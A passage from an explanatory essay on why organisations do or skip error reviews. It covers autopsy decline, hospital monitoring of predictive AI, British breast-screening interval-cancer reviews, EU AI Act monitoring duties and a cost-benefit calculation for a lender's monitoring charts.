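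A hospital that does fewer autopsies learns of fewer mistakes, so it appears more accurate. Doctors can then cite that record as a reason to do even fewer autopsies. Shojania and colleagues observe that many doctors never get the chance to learn about the major diagnoses they missed.

Later findings differ on how often autopsies reveal important missed diagnoses. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, a study of 1,800 cases in Berlin, found that 10.7% of autopsies in 2008 revealed a missed diagnosis that might have changed the patient's chance of survival. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit* found a rate of only 2.3% in the unit it studied. A manager of that unit could reasonably ask whether so many autopsies were worth the expense. Yet the hospital had raised its autopsy rate over the years and was examining 53.3% of the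 patients who died in intensive care, so the general decline in autopsies was not inevitable.

Researchers' continued interest did not stop the decline in autopsies, because publishing papers about autopsies does not pay for performing them. *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* counts more than 28,000 papers on the subject in 15 years and presents this as a sign that clinicians were still enthusiastic.

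Hospitals could have examined a small random sample of deaths, which would have cost less than examining half of them and revealed more than examining almost none. A hospital with 1,000 deaths a year could ask for permission to examine 50 chosen at random. If 8% of those examinations revealed a major missed diagnosis, four years of results would estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Families could refuse, and the sample would be less reliable if refusals were more common after some kinds of death, but the selection would not depend on doctors' guesses about where they had gone wrong.

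### How organisations monitor AI now

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI test it in some way, but many don't test it on their own patients. Nong and colleagues analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% used predictive models, such as those that identify high-risk patients. Of those that did, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. Local tests matter because the same score can mean different things in different hospitals, as the sepsis scores at Michigan and Emory showed.

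A local test before launch is not a review loop. In the survey's 2024 round, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of it after launch. This figure is encouraging, but it is self-reported and could cover anything from a yearly comparison of predictions with patients' outcomes to a check that the software was running.

Hospitals were more likely to do local tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger group or had built their own models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested why others might not: cost, too little technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and believing that nobody requires it. These closely resemble the reasons for the decline of the autopsy.

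Discussions of medical AI often cite a lower figure. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, include a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure is based on a review of approval documents for 692 devices, which counted the devices whose documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale. A manufacturer could have a monitoring plan without describing such a study in those documents. The 9% is therefore evidence of how little manufacturers disclose at approval, but it doesn't establish that the other 91% go unmonitored.

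*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Several participants said the cost of thorough monitoring was an obstacle, and some said organisations avoid it for that reason. Human review adds to the cost, and qualified people are hard to hire. One participant pointed out that a vendor has little reason to build monitoring tools if its customers won't pay for them.

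Other obstacles arise inside the organisation. One participant complained that organisations can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from human-subjects research rules. Another said it was unclear what the plan was after monitoring detected something unusual. A team in that position would spend effort finding problems without benefiting from fixing them. Participants also cited a shortage of reliable ground truth and the work of tracking performance over long periods.

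Rao and colleagues list these barriers but do not measure how often each one stops a monitoring programme, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. Their report is therefore more useful for identifying possible problems than for judging which ones are common. On its page about the report, NIST (2026) still lists how often to monitor as an open question.

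### Breast screening in Britain

Britain's breast screening programme has kept its reviews going for decades. It invites women from the age of 50 for a breast X-ray every three years. Some women whose X-rays look clear develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. These "interval cancers" provide natural outcomes for cases in which the readers had found nothing suspicious.

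The screening unit learns about interval cancers from hospitals and cancer registries. It retrieves the earlier X-rays, and experienced readers look for signs that the original readers could have acted on. They classify each case as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer can be biased by hindsight, so the middle category is useful for faint signs that most readers would have passed over.

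The programme also tests its readers directly through a scheme called PERFORMS. They examine sets of difficult X-rays with known answers and can compare their results with those of anonymous colleagues. Unlike airport screeners who see a seeded weapon, readers know they are taking a test, so their scores may not match their everyday performance. But they get the answers quickly, whereas an interval cancer may take years to appear.

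| | American hospital autopsy | British breast screening review |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The hospital, with no separate payment | The public health service, as part of the programme |
| How a missed case comes to light | Someone asks the family for permission and a pathologist examines the body | The patient develops symptoms, and a registry records the cancer |
| Who sees the result | The patient's doctors, if they follow it up | The screening unit, the readers, and the patient if she wants to know |
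| How blame is handled | Doctors may fear a lawsuit | Most cases are for learning, but the hospital must be open with the patient about a serious failure |

The programme also keeps readers' test scores largely confidential and doesn't publish a ranking of readers. A reader with persistently low scores gets help from a senior colleague. Readers therefore have less reason to resist the tests, although patients can't use the scores to choose a reader.

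The programme has probably survived largely because its funding is secure and outcomes arrive automatically. That is an inference from one programme, and survival does not prove that the reviews improve detection. Every unit takes part, so there are no unreviewed readers for comparison.

Interval cancers are now used to test AI as well. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two readers or to screening in which AI sorted the X-rays by risk and marked suspicious areas. In early results, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the other. But researchers couldn't tell from those results how many cancers each method had missed. Some of the extra cancers might also have grown too slowly to cause harm.

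The trial's results on interval cancers appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, about three years after the last women joined. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure, but they did not show that it was better. A unit that screened 10,000 women could expect only about 16 interval cancers over two years, so answering a question like this requires a national registry or a very large trial.

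### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must monitor them (Article 72), and so must the organisations that use them (Article 26). Those organisations must follow the provider's instructions when monitoring, and report serious incidents. The Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the lender's system if the lender operated in the EU. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

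Together, these duties don't create a review loop. Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with suitable training, but not to check whether those people's confidence matches their record. It also requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A lender that kept them for only six months would delete the evidence six months before its loans reached their judging date.

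Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that had budgeted for monitoring only because of the law could postpone that monitoring.

American banks have no comparable duty, since supervisors won't criticise them solely for ignoring the Federal Reserve's guidance on outcomes analysis. Supervisors could still criticise a bank that stopped comparing its loan forecasts with defaults if the resulting losses made it unsafe, but by then it would be too late for the comparison to prevent those losses.

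A legal duty can still help. Nong's team suggested that one reason for skipping tests is the belief that nobody requires them, and a legal duty removes that reason. The monitoring team can also cite the duty when managers look for savings. But the Medicare rule on autopsies shows that a duty to try can achieve little when nobody pays for the work or checks the results.

### When a review loop pays for itself

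The lender can estimate how much an early warning is worth. Its 30 extra defaults a month cost \$150,000. Suppose correct forecasts would have let it avoid half of that loss, and that without the monthly charts it would notice the problem six months later. If the chance of such a failure is 20% a year, the charts are worth

$$0.20 \times 0.5 \times \$150{,}000 \times 6 = \$90{,}000 \text{ a year.}$$

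They cost \$30,000, so they seem well worth keeping. The whole loop costs about \$265,000 and doesn't pay for itself on this benefit alone. But most of its other parts do different jobs, so the lender should compare each part's cost with what it can find.

The \$90,000 is also an overestimate, because it doesn't subtract lost income. To avoid 15 defaults a month, the lender in practice has to refuse a group of risky applicants, and it loses \$556 in income for each one who would have repaid.

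| True default risk among those refused | Applicants refused each month | Monthly saving after lost income | Yearly value of the charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| 30% | 50 | $55,540 | $66,600 |
| 12% | 125 | $13,840 | $16,600 |

If the system can pick out borrowers with a 30% risk, the charts are still worth more than twice what they cost. If the best it can do is find borrowers with a 12% risk, the charts cost more than they save, because the lender breaks even at a 10% risk and loses little by lending to those borrowers. A manager would then have a good argument for cutting the charts.

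The manager also has a point if the lender would soon notice the problem anyway, because a warning that comes one month sooner, instead of six, is worth at most \$15,000 a year. A lender ten times as large would save ten times as much from charts that cost little more to run. The same effect of scale helps explain why small hospitals test their AI less often. They could share the cost by pooling their results, as long as each hospital could still see its own.

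A long run of good results should lower the estimated chance of failure. Suppose the lender's 20% estimate carries as much weight as five years of experience with one failure. After ten more years of checking without a failure, it would have one failure in 15 years, and the value of the charts would fall to

$$\frac{1}{15} \times 0.5 \times \$150{,}000 \times 6 = \$30{,}000 .$$

The charts would then only just cover their cost, even on the generous assumption about whom the lender refuses. The lender could reasonably run them quarterly instead of monthly. It could also stop most of the random approvals after the first full year of results, once it knows roughly how refused applicants would have done. If employer calls keep finding nothing, it could make fewer of them.

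Only years in which the lender checked can count towards those ten. A hospital that has found no missed diagnoses because it does no autopsies has learned nothing about its error rate. For the same reason, the lender should keep a small random sample in every part of the loop that it cuts. It should expand the loop again when it changes the model, when it starts lending to a new kind of borrower or when the economy turns, because its good record came from different conditions.

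The calculation includes only the lender's money. A borrower who defaults on a loan they should never have received may spend years in debt, and a patient with a missed diagnosis may die. Neither harm appears in the budget of the team that pays for the review, so an organisation that reviews only up to its own break-even point will usually review less than the people affected by its decisions would want.
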